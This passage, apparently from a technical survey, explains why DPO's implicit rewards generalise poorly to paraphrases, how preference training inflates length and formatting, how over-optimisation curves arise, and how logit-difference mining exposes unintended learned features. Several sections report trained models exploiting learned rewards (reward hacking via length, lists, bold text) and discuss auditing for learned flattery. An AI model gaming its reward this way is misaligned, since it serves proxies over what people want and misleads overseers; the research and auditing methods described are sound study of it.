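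*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this argument fails. Suppose we want every correct answer to have a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. We can multiply the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The margin is then exactly $\delta$, and the total probability of a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and a beta of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model had one chance in $10^{20}$ of writing a correct answer, the new model would have at most about two in $10^{16}$. It would rank every pair correctly but, in practice, never solve the problem.

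They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid and an invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit rewards picked the valid route with 0.993 accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 0.980. But when the implicit reward model generated routes itself, none were valid, even for the networks it had trained on.

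### How a training pair changes the scores of other responses

Razin and colleagues instead attribute the gap to how a training step on one pair changes the rewards of responses outside that pair. The training prompt is $x$, its two responses are $y^+$ and $y^-$, and $\bar y$ is another response, to a prompt $\bar x$. They simplify the mathematics by holding the network's hidden vectors fixed and training only the last layer.

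In an explicit reward model, the last layer is a single vector $u$. The network reads the prompt and the whole response, summarises them in a hidden vector $h_{x,y}$, and the reward is the inner product of $u$ and $h_{x,y}$. With $\eta$ for the step size and $m$ for the margin, one training step changes the reward of $\bar y$ by

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}} = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

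The reward for $\bar y$ rises if its hidden vector aligns more closely with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Hidden vectors encode meaning, so training on "yes" can also raise the reward for "certainly".

In an implicit reward model, the last layer is a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The change is then approximately

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}} \approx \eta\,\beta^2\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle - \sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\right].$$

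The sums run over every combination of a token in $\bar y$ and a token in the training response. Similarity of hidden vectors still matters, but these vectors now represent the text before each token, and a coefficient $\rho$ multiplies each similarity. Let $a$ be the training token and $b$ the token in $\bar y$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the model's next-token probabilities at their respective positions. Then

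$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(b) - q(a) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. For identical tokens, $\rho$ is never negative, so the effect resembles the one in the explicit model. For different tokens, $\rho$ can be negative, and it tends to be when each token would have been likely in the other's place. Synonyms fit that description well. Training on a preferred word can therefore lower the reward of another word that means the same, and it does so most strongly where the contexts are alike.

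Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, the answers are single words, and people prefer "yes" to "no". The probabilities below are invented:

| Word scored | Probability | $\rho$ with "yes" (chosen) | $\rho$ with "no" (rejected) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
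| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The net effect is the first coefficient minus the second, and the change in reward is proportional to it. The reward for "certainly" falls exactly as much as the reward for "never", even though "certainly" agrees with the preferred answer. The model has learned to rank "yes" above "no", but not to rank "certainly" above "never".

An explicit reward model takes the word as input before scoring it, so the word's meaning can affect the hidden vector used for the score. An implicit reward model scores all four words from the prompt's hidden vector, so their scores differ only through each word's own vector in the output matrix. Training moves the vectors of "yes" and "no" but not those of "certainly" and "never", which lose probability only because "yes" gains more than "no" loses.

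### A theorem about unseen words

Razin and colleagues proved this in a theorem that assumes the hidden vectors stay fixed, every training response is one token long, both kinds of model can rank the training pairs perfectly, and the training steps are small enough. The theorem compares the models on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training. Every such pair stays tied under the implicit rewards, however long training lasts and however well the hidden vectors encode meaning, so the accuracy is 0.5 if a tie counts as half right. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. How many pairs it ranks correctly depends on how well the hidden vectors are organised.

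The theorem's assumptions are far from ordinary DPO, where a large preference dataset contains all the common words, responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the hidden vectors change during training. Changes to the hidden vectors can spread a preference to words outside the pair, for better or worse. This is how "Yes" gained probability when researchers trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". The theorem isolates one mechanism, and experiments are needed to measure how strong it is when all the model's parameters train together.

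### Agreeing in different words

The controlled experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing responses, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each to prefer agreement on 80 prompts, this time updating all the parameters. They then replaced the responses with new ones, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

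| Responses | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1.0 | 0.019 |

The numbers are averages over the four models and three random seeds. Results were similar for other step sizes and for values of beta from 0.005 to 0.1.

An accuracy of 0.02 means that the implicit rewards reversed the preference on nearly every pair, whereas the theorem predicts ties. Negative coefficients can reverse the preference in longer responses by lowering the rewards of words similar to the chosen ones and raising the rewards of words similar to the rejected ones.

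The choice of words may also have exaggerated the result. In training, only rejected responses opened with "My", and none opened with "I". Both paraphrases that express agreement open with "My", while both that express disagreement open with "I". DPO directly lowers the implicit reward for "My" as a first word, and this could outweigh the rewards for all the later words. If the opening word flips the reward, then the reward does depend on wording, but the result doesn't establish that synonyms of preferred words usually lose reward. Agreeing paraphrases that open with a word absent from the training responses would test that better. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly despite the same misleading openings.

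### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds each. GPT-4.1 rewrote both responses in each of 200 test pairs, keeping the meaning and changing as many words as possible, and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 valid. GPT-5 mini checked all 400 and flagged nine. The last three rows of the table cover tests of mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject as well as wording.

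| Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 |

The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit rewards in all 18 comparisons on the paraphrased pairs, and in most comparisons on the translated pairs. On new subjects, the implicit rewards were as accurate or more accurate, which suggests that they aren't simply a worse kind of reward. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit rewards are sometimes more accurate.

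These results support the explanation less firmly than the win counts suggest. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and that of the implicit rewards by 6.7, so the gap between them already existed on the original pairs and barely grew. Translation, which replaces nearly every word, lowered the explicit model's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and that of the implicit rewards by only 3. If implicit rewards depended on exact strings alone, translation should have lowered their accuracy most. They must depend partly on something that translation preserves, which could be meaning or a cruder feature such as length.

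In reply to the first point, Razin and colleagues argue that unseen pairs from the same dataset also change the wording, because they resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. That is plausible, and it may explain why Lin and colleagues found a tie on such pairs. They trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, about 50 times as many as Razin and colleagues, and with more training data, fewer of the wordings in the test set are new. A production model trained on a large dataset may therefore depend less on exact wording than these experiments suggest.

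The effect is much larger in the mathematics data. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds of model scored about 0.97 on unseen RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which Razin and colleagues classify as a change of wording within the same subject, the explicit model scored 0.988 and the implicit rewards scored 0.515, barely above chance. However, the two datasets may differ in more than wording, and the explicit model's high score could come from a superficial trait shared by the correct solutions in both datasets.

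Other checks narrow down the cause. Both kinds of model fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so the implicit rewards weren't undertrained. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward left the pattern unchanged, which suggests that methods like SimPO would share the problem. Averaging the explicit model's hidden vectors over all positions in the response also left the pattern unchanged, so the explicit model's advantage doesn't come from using only the end of the response.

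The most informative variant shows the model a response, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward is also a token probability, but the token is always the same and the model has read the whole response first. The variant was about as robust as the ordinary explicit model, scoring 0.667 on the paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs and 0.918 on RewardBench mathematics after training on RewardMATH. This fits the idea that the problem comes from scoring a response by the probability of its own words.

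### What a high reward on a phrase can mean

If "I completely understand your frustration" has a high total reward in a customer service model, training may have reinforced that particular sentence rather than empathy in general. "That sounds really annoying" might have a negative reward in the same place. A strong dependence on the exact sentence would not prove that the labellers liked stock phrases, because they may have rewarded empathy every time, while the chosen responses mostly expressed it in those words.

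An auditor can also make the opposite mistake, dismissing a suspicion that a model has learned to flatter because a flattering sentence they wrote has a negative reward. The training data may have contained flattery in other words, and training may have made those words more likely and the auditor's sentence less likely.

In the four-word example, raising the logit of "yes" by 0.5 and lowering that of "no" by 0.5 increases the probability of "yes" from 0.40 to 0.56 and reduces that of "certainly" from 0.30 to 0.25. With a beta of 0.1, "certainly" has a token reward of −0.017, even though the probability that the model agrees, with either word, rises from 0.70 to 0.81. Adding the two probabilities under each model before taking the log-ratio gives a reward of +0.015, which has the right sign.

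This kind of sum is practical when a meaning can be expressed in only a few short ways, but the meaning of a whole sentence can be expressed in far too many. One can instead have both models answer the same prompts many times and count how often each expresses empathy or flattery, whatever the wording.

### The paraphrase check

A test that takes less work is to rewrite the passage, score it again and check whether its reward keeps the same sign. The prompt and the text before the passage should stay the same, since a token's reward depends on its prefix. The comparison should use the total reward for the passage and everything after it, because the words of two paraphrases don't line up and credit can move from one word to a neighbour. Several rewrites are better than one, and they should be about as long as the original so that a preference for length doesn't affect the result.

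The sign of the reward alone can be misleading, because a text's average reward also depends on who wrote it. A rewrite by a person or another model can therefore change the sign for reasons unrelated to meaning.

The benchmark *reWordBench* (2025) suggests a way around this. It tests whether reward models give consistent results when the wording or format of their input changes but the meaning doesn't. Exact equivalence in meaning is hard to achieve, so the benchmark compares rankings instead of single scores. If a change of style affects both responses in a pair equally, their order should stay the same. For the customer service model, a researcher could write a curt counterpart to the empathetic sentence, have one person paraphrase both, and check whether the empathetic version still has the higher reward.

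If the order holds across many rewrites, the preference extends beyond one string, though it could still depend on something all the rewrites share, such as their topic. A useful reverse check is to change the meaning while keeping nearly all the words, for instance by turning "I completely understand your frustration" into "I completely dismiss your frustration". If the reward follows meaning, it should fall.

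If the order doesn't hold, an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can help explain why. Suppose it ranks every empathetic version above its curt counterpart, while the implicit rewards do so only for the original sentence. Then the data probably favoured empathy, and the dependence on wording came from how the implicit reward works. If the explicit model also favours only the original, the labels may have rewarded the stock phrase itself. This comparison requires the preference data, which outsiders often don't have.

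A single failure is weak evidence, because the implicit rewards in the UltraFeedback experiment ranked only 58% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, even though the data contained those preferences. The check is more informative when one repeats it on dozens of passages that seem to express the same preference and compares the share that pass with the share for passages picked at random.

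## Length and formatting as test cases for spurious features

The paraphrase check needs rewrites of equal length because preference training often makes models favour long answers. Researchers have measured this bias many times, so it is a fair test of whether token rewards can expose spurious features. Length is hard to see in token rewards because no particular word makes a response long. Formatting is easier to see because bold markers and bullets are themselves tokens.

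### How a total can favour length

Suppose two responses both have an average token reward of 0.01. If one has 300 tokens and the other 150, their implicit rewards are 3.0 and 1.5, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the longer one 82% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, a token reward of 0.01 means that training raised the token's probability by about 10%, which would appear in the shaded text as only a faint, even tint.

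If the average token reward were −0.01, a 300-token response would total −3.0 and a 150-token response −1.5, so the shorter response would have the higher implicit reward. Adding up token rewards therefore magnifies the average, whether it is positive or negative. The average tends to be positive for text that the trained model wrote, so its long answers tend to have higher implicit rewards than its short ones, even if training taught the model nothing about length.

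### The decision to stop

A language model finishes an answer by writing a special end-of-text token. Suppose the reference model writes it with a probability of 1% at every position, which gives an average length of 100 tokens, and training halves that probability. With a beta of 0.1:

| Next token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of text | 0.010 | 0.005 | −0.069 |
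| Anything else | 0.990 | 0.995 | +0.0005 |

The answers are now twice as long on average, but the implicit reward for each ordinary token has risen by only 0.0005. Only the end-of-text token, which printed text usually omits, has a noticeable score. Theory predicts this pattern if people value each extra token at about 0.0005, because writing one more token doesn't change the value of the text to come, so each ordinary token gets only its own reward.

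A lower probability of stopping can't account for the offset of 0.01 in the earlier example. The ordinary tokens already had a combined probability of 0.99, so taking probability from the end-of-text token can raise their rewards by at most 0.001. Most of the offset must come from changes in which words the model chooses.

Real answers usually stop at the end of a sentence, which makes the effect easier to find. If the reference stops after a certain sentence 30% of the time and the trained model does so 10% of the time, the end-of-text token scores −0.110 there, and continuing scores +0.025. Both models assign a probability to stopping even where the text continues, so an auditor can compute the reward of the end-of-text token after every sentence. Credit for length can also appear much earlier, because an opening like "Here are ten reasons" largely determines how long the answer will be.

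### A small gap in the data, a large one in the answers

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Chosen dialogue replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower beta led to longer answers.

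To find out why, Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on length. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variance among the trained models' own answers, but little or none among the responses in the dataset. They conclude that the implicit reward overvalues length in texts unlike the training data, and that the model exploits this.

Part of this result would appear even if the model had learned no preference for length, because each token of a model's own answers adds implicit reward on average. The random-label control described earlier would show how large that part is, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar regression on Pythia models of three sizes, in which length explained more of the variance in models that had stayed closer to the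 reference. The automatic gain should instead make length explain more as a model moves away from the reference, at least while the changes are small, because doubling the changes in log-probability roughly quadruples the average gain per token but only doubles the random variation around it. Length also explained more in smaller models, which suggests that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features.

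Park and colleagues' remedy, the R-DPO method mentioned earlier, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the model maximises. The margin inside the DPO loss then becomes

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big).$$

When the chosen response is longer, the last term accounts for part of the preference, so the log-ratios need to account for less of it. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data) and reached its best win rate at that point. With the penalty, the win rate kept rising through two epochs and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so the improvement is unlikely to be an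 artefact of the judging.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute length bias to the DPO loss as well as the data. For a few example pairs, they plotted each token's log-ratio as a bar and the summed rewards as curves. The gap between the curves could reflect quality when the two responses were equally long, but when one was much longer, its extra tokens could determine the size of the gap. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and its modified likelihood shortened answers by 10% to 40%.

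Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, randomly samples tokens from the longer response to match the length of the shorter one, then computes the margin from equal numbers of tokens. In the example with 300 and 150 tokens, it would use all 150 tokens of the short response and a random 150 of the long one. Both totals would be about 1.5, so the margin would be near zero.

A longer response contributes more gradient terms, one per token, but a larger margin shrinks the weight that all the terms in the pair share. So it is only partly right to argue that overestimated margins give pairs with long chosen responses too much influence on training.

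The SamPO paper's most direct test used two subsets of UltraFeedback with 27,000 pairs each. In one the chosen response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. A Tulu 2 model with 13 billion parameters averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after DPO on the first subset, but only 40.6 after DPO on the second. SamPO raised the second average to 49.7. Much of the drop came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The model's IFEval score fell from 37.2 before training to 6.0 after DPO on the second subset. Some of those instructions ask for a minimum number of words, so a model that has learned to be brief will fail them however well it writes.

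The table gives SamPO's results on full datasets. The UltraFeedback win rates are length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2. The win rates for the other two datasets are against the fine-tuned starting model, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model and data | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, SamPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | 372 | 339 | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 422 | 375 | 23.2% | 32.0% |
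| Pythia 2.8B, dialogues | 250 | 113 | 74.5% | 82.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 54 | 70 | 61.0% | 65.7% |

SamPO won more often in all four rows, but its summaries were longer than DPO's. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) found the same in a retest on MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 human annotators. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote 421 tokens on average after SamPO, compared with 385 after DPO and 289 before training with either method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there was no clear difference between the two methods.

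Equal sampling removes the advantage of having more terms in the sum, but the model can still learn the annotators' preference for long answers. The sampling may even strengthen one part of that preference. When the long response is the chosen one, SamPO always includes the short response's end-of-text token, which training pushes down. If the long response is twice as long, SamPO includes its end-of-text token, which training pushes up, only about half the time, so on balance the model learns not to stop.

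In the retest, R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the lengthening that DPO had caused, but its implicit rewards then leaned towards short answers. Ferrara and colleagues detected this by comparing how accurately the implicit rewards predicted human choices on held-out pairs with and without a large difference in length. After DPO, the small model was 12.6 percentage points more accurate on pairs with a large difference, as one would expect if it relied on length. After R-DPO, it was 4 points less accurate on those pairs.

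### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Correcting for length doesn't remove everything that an implicit reward overvalues. The evidence comes from curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first drew for explicit reward models. They let one fixed reward model play the part of the human judges and trained another to imitate it. As a language model optimised the imitation, they could track its score under the original. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

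$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then falls.

In their over-optimisation study, Rafailov and colleagues found similar humps for DPO, IPO and SLiC, none of which uses a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with seven values of beta, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true score. Models allowed to move far from the reference often did best after only a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The 1-billion model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the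 formula, so the hump is better established than its exact shape.

When they added Park and colleagues' length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hump remained, and they suggest the penalty may even have made over-optimisation worse. Length can't have been the only problem, but the curves don't identify the others. Among models of the same size, neither of the usual training statistics, the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs, indicated which model wrote better summaries.

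### Searching for the likeliest text

One way to find out what a reward overvalues is to search for text that scores highly on it. For an ideally trained model, the formula from the derivation of DPO rearranges to

$$\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - V(x).$$

Since $V(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, the most likely response has the highest total of reward plus $\beta$ times its log-probability under the reference model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues show that the same holds for unfinished text if the value of the prefix is added to the reward so far. Searching for likely text therefore means searching for high reward, with a preference for text that is likely under the reference model.

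They tested this with beam search, which extends several partial texts, called beams, by a token at a time and keeps the most likely. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries of 256 posts from the Reddit data with the ones people had chosen. For models trained with three values of beta, using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour length. A GPT-J model trained with PPO also improved with two beams and got worse with more.

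Rafailov and colleagues take the long output as a sign that the search exploited the learned reward, but one of their samples suggests that the reference term may have drawn the search to the extra text instead. Given a post about a mother who had pricked her hand on a used syringe at work, the model with 20 beams wrote a reasonable summary and then began copying the post word for word. Once a model starts copying, the next word is almost certain under both the trained model and the reference, so the copied tokens should have rewards near zero.

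Beam search's scoring could add to the problem. Common beam-search software divides the total log-probability of a text by its length, so a long run of near-certain words improves the average. Without that division, the search would tend to favour short outputs, because every extra token lowers the total. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the extra length comes from the search alone. Computing the implicit rewards of the long summaries would show whether the trained model overvalues them.

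### Formatting

Reward models often learn formatting preferences from the judges whose choices they are trained on. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that a reward model became substantially biased when less than 1% of its training data was biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes reward models that favour lists even when prose would suit the question better, perhaps because lists are overrepresented among the responses annotators preferred.

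The bias can also arise without a judge, when one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, as in the Olmo 3 recipe. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show what such a fixed pair of models does to the data. If the two models use some formatting feature in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their answers, then guessing the chosen response from that feature alone succeeds with probability

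$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%, then in an equal mix of their answers, guessing which model wrote each one from the presence of bold text alone is right 80% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't change that.

Curci and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems using 11 formatting features, not including length. It rated a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. Training a small Olmo 2 model on data from single model pairs lowered its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while training it on data from many models, ranked by a judge, raised the score by 4.8. Yet the implicit rewards fitted the single-pair data better, with about 27% higher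 accuracy.

They call this reward hacking. A clearer difference in quality would also make pairs easier to rank, so the accuracy alone doesn't prove reward hacking. They also did not remove the formatting features to see whether the benchmark scores would recover. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of the four models they trained. That fits their explanation, although the gains were much smaller than those from judged data.

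*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares answers by Gemma 2 and Llama 3 before and after DPO. Both models' answers became longer and contained more bold markers and paragraph breaks when an ordinary reward model had labelled the training pairs. Labels from a corrected reward model mostly prevented this. Both this comparison and the study by Curci and colleagues counted features in whole responses and did not examine token rewards.

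Ferrara and colleagues came closer to a token-level reading. They added a signature to every answer in UltraFeedback and simulated 60 annotators, most of whom favoured names typical of women. DPO raised the probability that a small Qwen model gave such names at the signature position from 0.498 to 0.964. Before multiplying by beta, the log-ratio is +0.66 for women's names as a group and −2.63 for men's. Shading tokens by implicit reward would therefore show the bias only faintly in an answer signed with a woman's name, but clearly if the name were replaced with a man's.

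Ferrara and colleagues' formatting results on MultiPref show why it helps to examine rewards as well as outputs. The annotators favoured Markdown (the notation for bold text, headings and lists) about as strongly as they favoured length. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, but it raised the share containing Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the noise. Yet the model had learned to score Markdown highly. Its implicit rewards predicted human choices 6.6 points more accurately when just one of the two responses contained Markdown. This gap vanished when the researchers added a term to the loss that accounts for the annotators' bias towards Markdown, so it probably didn't arise because those pairs were easier.

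Correcting one feature can strengthen another. With a higher length penalty, R-DPO cut the small model's answers to 138 tokens, and the share of them containing Markdown rose to 70%.

Ferrara and colleagues also proved that if all annotators favour a feature, preference labels can't show whether it is spurious, because the labels would be the same if the feature did make answers better. Token rewards learned from those labels can't show this either, so someone has to decide which features should count.

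### Which features shading can reveal

Shading works best for a feature that depends on one choice at one position, such as a name or a stock opening, and less well for features that involve many tokens. Suppose the reference model starts a list with a probability of 0.2 and the trained model with 0.6. At a beta of 0.1, the first bullet scores +0.110. After that, both models will almost certainly continue the list, and a bullet whose probability rises from 0.95 to 0.98 scores +0.003. A ten-item list would have one coloured bullet and nine pale ones, even though the trained model may have learned to favour the whole list.

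Line breaks are harder to interpret, because they can start a list, a new paragraph or a new step in a calculation. Line breaks also scored highly in the arithmetic answers discussed earlier, whether the answer was right or wrong. A feature that the model has learned to leave out, such as a caveat, has no token to shade.

| Feature | What shading can show | A more informative measurement |
|---|---|---|
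| Name or stock opening | The first token that sets it apart | Rewards of the alternatives at the same position |
| List | Mainly the first bullet | Total rewards of the same content as a list and as prose |
| Bold text | Opening markers, where bold was optional | Number of markers in answers from both models |
| Missing caveat | Nothing | Total reward after inserting the caveat |
| Length | Almost nothing | Reward of stopping after each sentence, and the length of answers from both models |

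Comparisons of total reward need a correction for length, because a list and a paragraph with the same content rarely have the same number of tokens. If the average token reward is 0.01, a list with 40 more tokens than the paragraph gains 0.4 from length alone. Writing longer and shorter versions of each makes it possible to estimate the effect of length and subtract it.

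## Finding unexpected learned features by pooling token differences over many texts

Comparing a list with the same content in prose only helps an auditor who already suspects that the model favours lists. Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that humans write these benchmarks, which therefore cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of. One way round this is to look at how training changed the probability of every word the model could have written, not only the words in the text.

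### From one response to the whole vocabulary

A model's vocabulary typically has 100,000 tokens or more, but at each position shading uses only the one that occurs in the text. Suppose preference training has taught a model to recommend chocolate. Shading an answer about bicycle repair won't reveal this, because the word doesn't occur there. But at many positions in that answer, the trained model may give "chocolate" a higher probability than the reference does, even if both probabilities are far too small for either model to write the word. Recording which tokens' probabilities rise most at thousands of positions could therefore expose the habit, even if no prompt asks for a recipe.

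The main method of this kind compares the two models' raw scores, or logits. Write $\ell(v \mid s)$ for the logit of token $v$ after prefix $s$. Then

$$\log \pi(v \mid s) = \ell(v \mid s) - \log \sum_u e^{\ell(u \mid s)}.$$

The last term is the same for every token at that position. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)} = \ell_\theta(v \mid s) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s) - c(s),$$

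where $c(s)$ depends on the prefix but not on the token. At any one position, the logit difference, the log-ratio and the token reward (beta times the log-ratio) therefore all rank the tokens in the same order. Here is an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, where $c(s)$ is 0.486:

| Token | Reference logit | Trained logit | Logit difference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | −0.286 |
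| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | +0.514 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.014 |

Both columns of differences put B first and A last, but their signs differ for A, whose logit rose while its probability fell from 0.67 to 0.50. Methods that use only the ranking at each position can work with either quantity, but methods that use signs or sizes can give different results depending on which one they use.

### Counting the tokens that rise most often

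In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) pool these rankings over 1,000 ordinary web texts. They run the first 30 tokens of each text through both models, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how many lists each token appears in and report the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

If the lists were random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token would appear in about 0.1% of them. A token that appears in 10% of them has risen unusually far in many unrelated contexts. Counting appearances worked better than ranking tokens by their mean or median logit difference, which gave noisy results or none at all.

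One of their test models was a small Qwen3 model trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. Where $c(s)$ is close to zero, a rise of 2.94 makes a token about 19 times as likely. A token's probability would go from one in a million to about one in 53,000, so the model would still hardly ever write it in an unrelated text. We can find such a change by ranking the whole vocabulary, but would miss it if we only read the model's answers.

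The settings need little tuning. Results were good on a diluted version of the cake model with 100 or more tokens per list, about ten or more positions per text and at least a few hundred texts. The method needs no access to a model's internals, and log-probabilities from a commercial provider would be enough. However, providers often return only the few most likely tokens, and the interesting changes may be among much less likely ones.

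### Separating several themes

Training can teach several things at once, and a single list of tokens mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They build a matrix $M$ with one row per position and one column per token, keep the largest positive logit differences in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then look for two much smaller matrices without negative entries such that

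$$M \approx WH.$$

Each row of $H$ describes a theme by giving every token a weight, and $W$ records how strongly each theme appears at each position. Tokens that tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same theme. The analyst has to choose the number of themes.

They applied this to a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five themes. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly code-related words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The fourth grouped lower-case word endings, and the fifth grouped words with the same capitalisation and leading space.

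The code theme also included "guard" and "Track". The training documents often used invented names such as "CodeGuard" and mentioned tracking numbers, and the model learned these along with the false facts. Nobody had meant to teach them, and an auditor would probably not have thought to test for them.

### Comparison with activation differences

An earlier method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the two models' activations, which are the numbers each layer of a network produces as it processes a token. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced it. The method takes both models' middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, subtracts one model's from the other's, and averages the differences at each of the five positions. One can turn the average into a list of tokens, for example by feeding it to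 the network's output layer. One can also add it to the activations while the trained model writes, which pushes the text towards the training data. For example, a model trained to express a love of cats, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, began its answer with a "cozy cat coffee".

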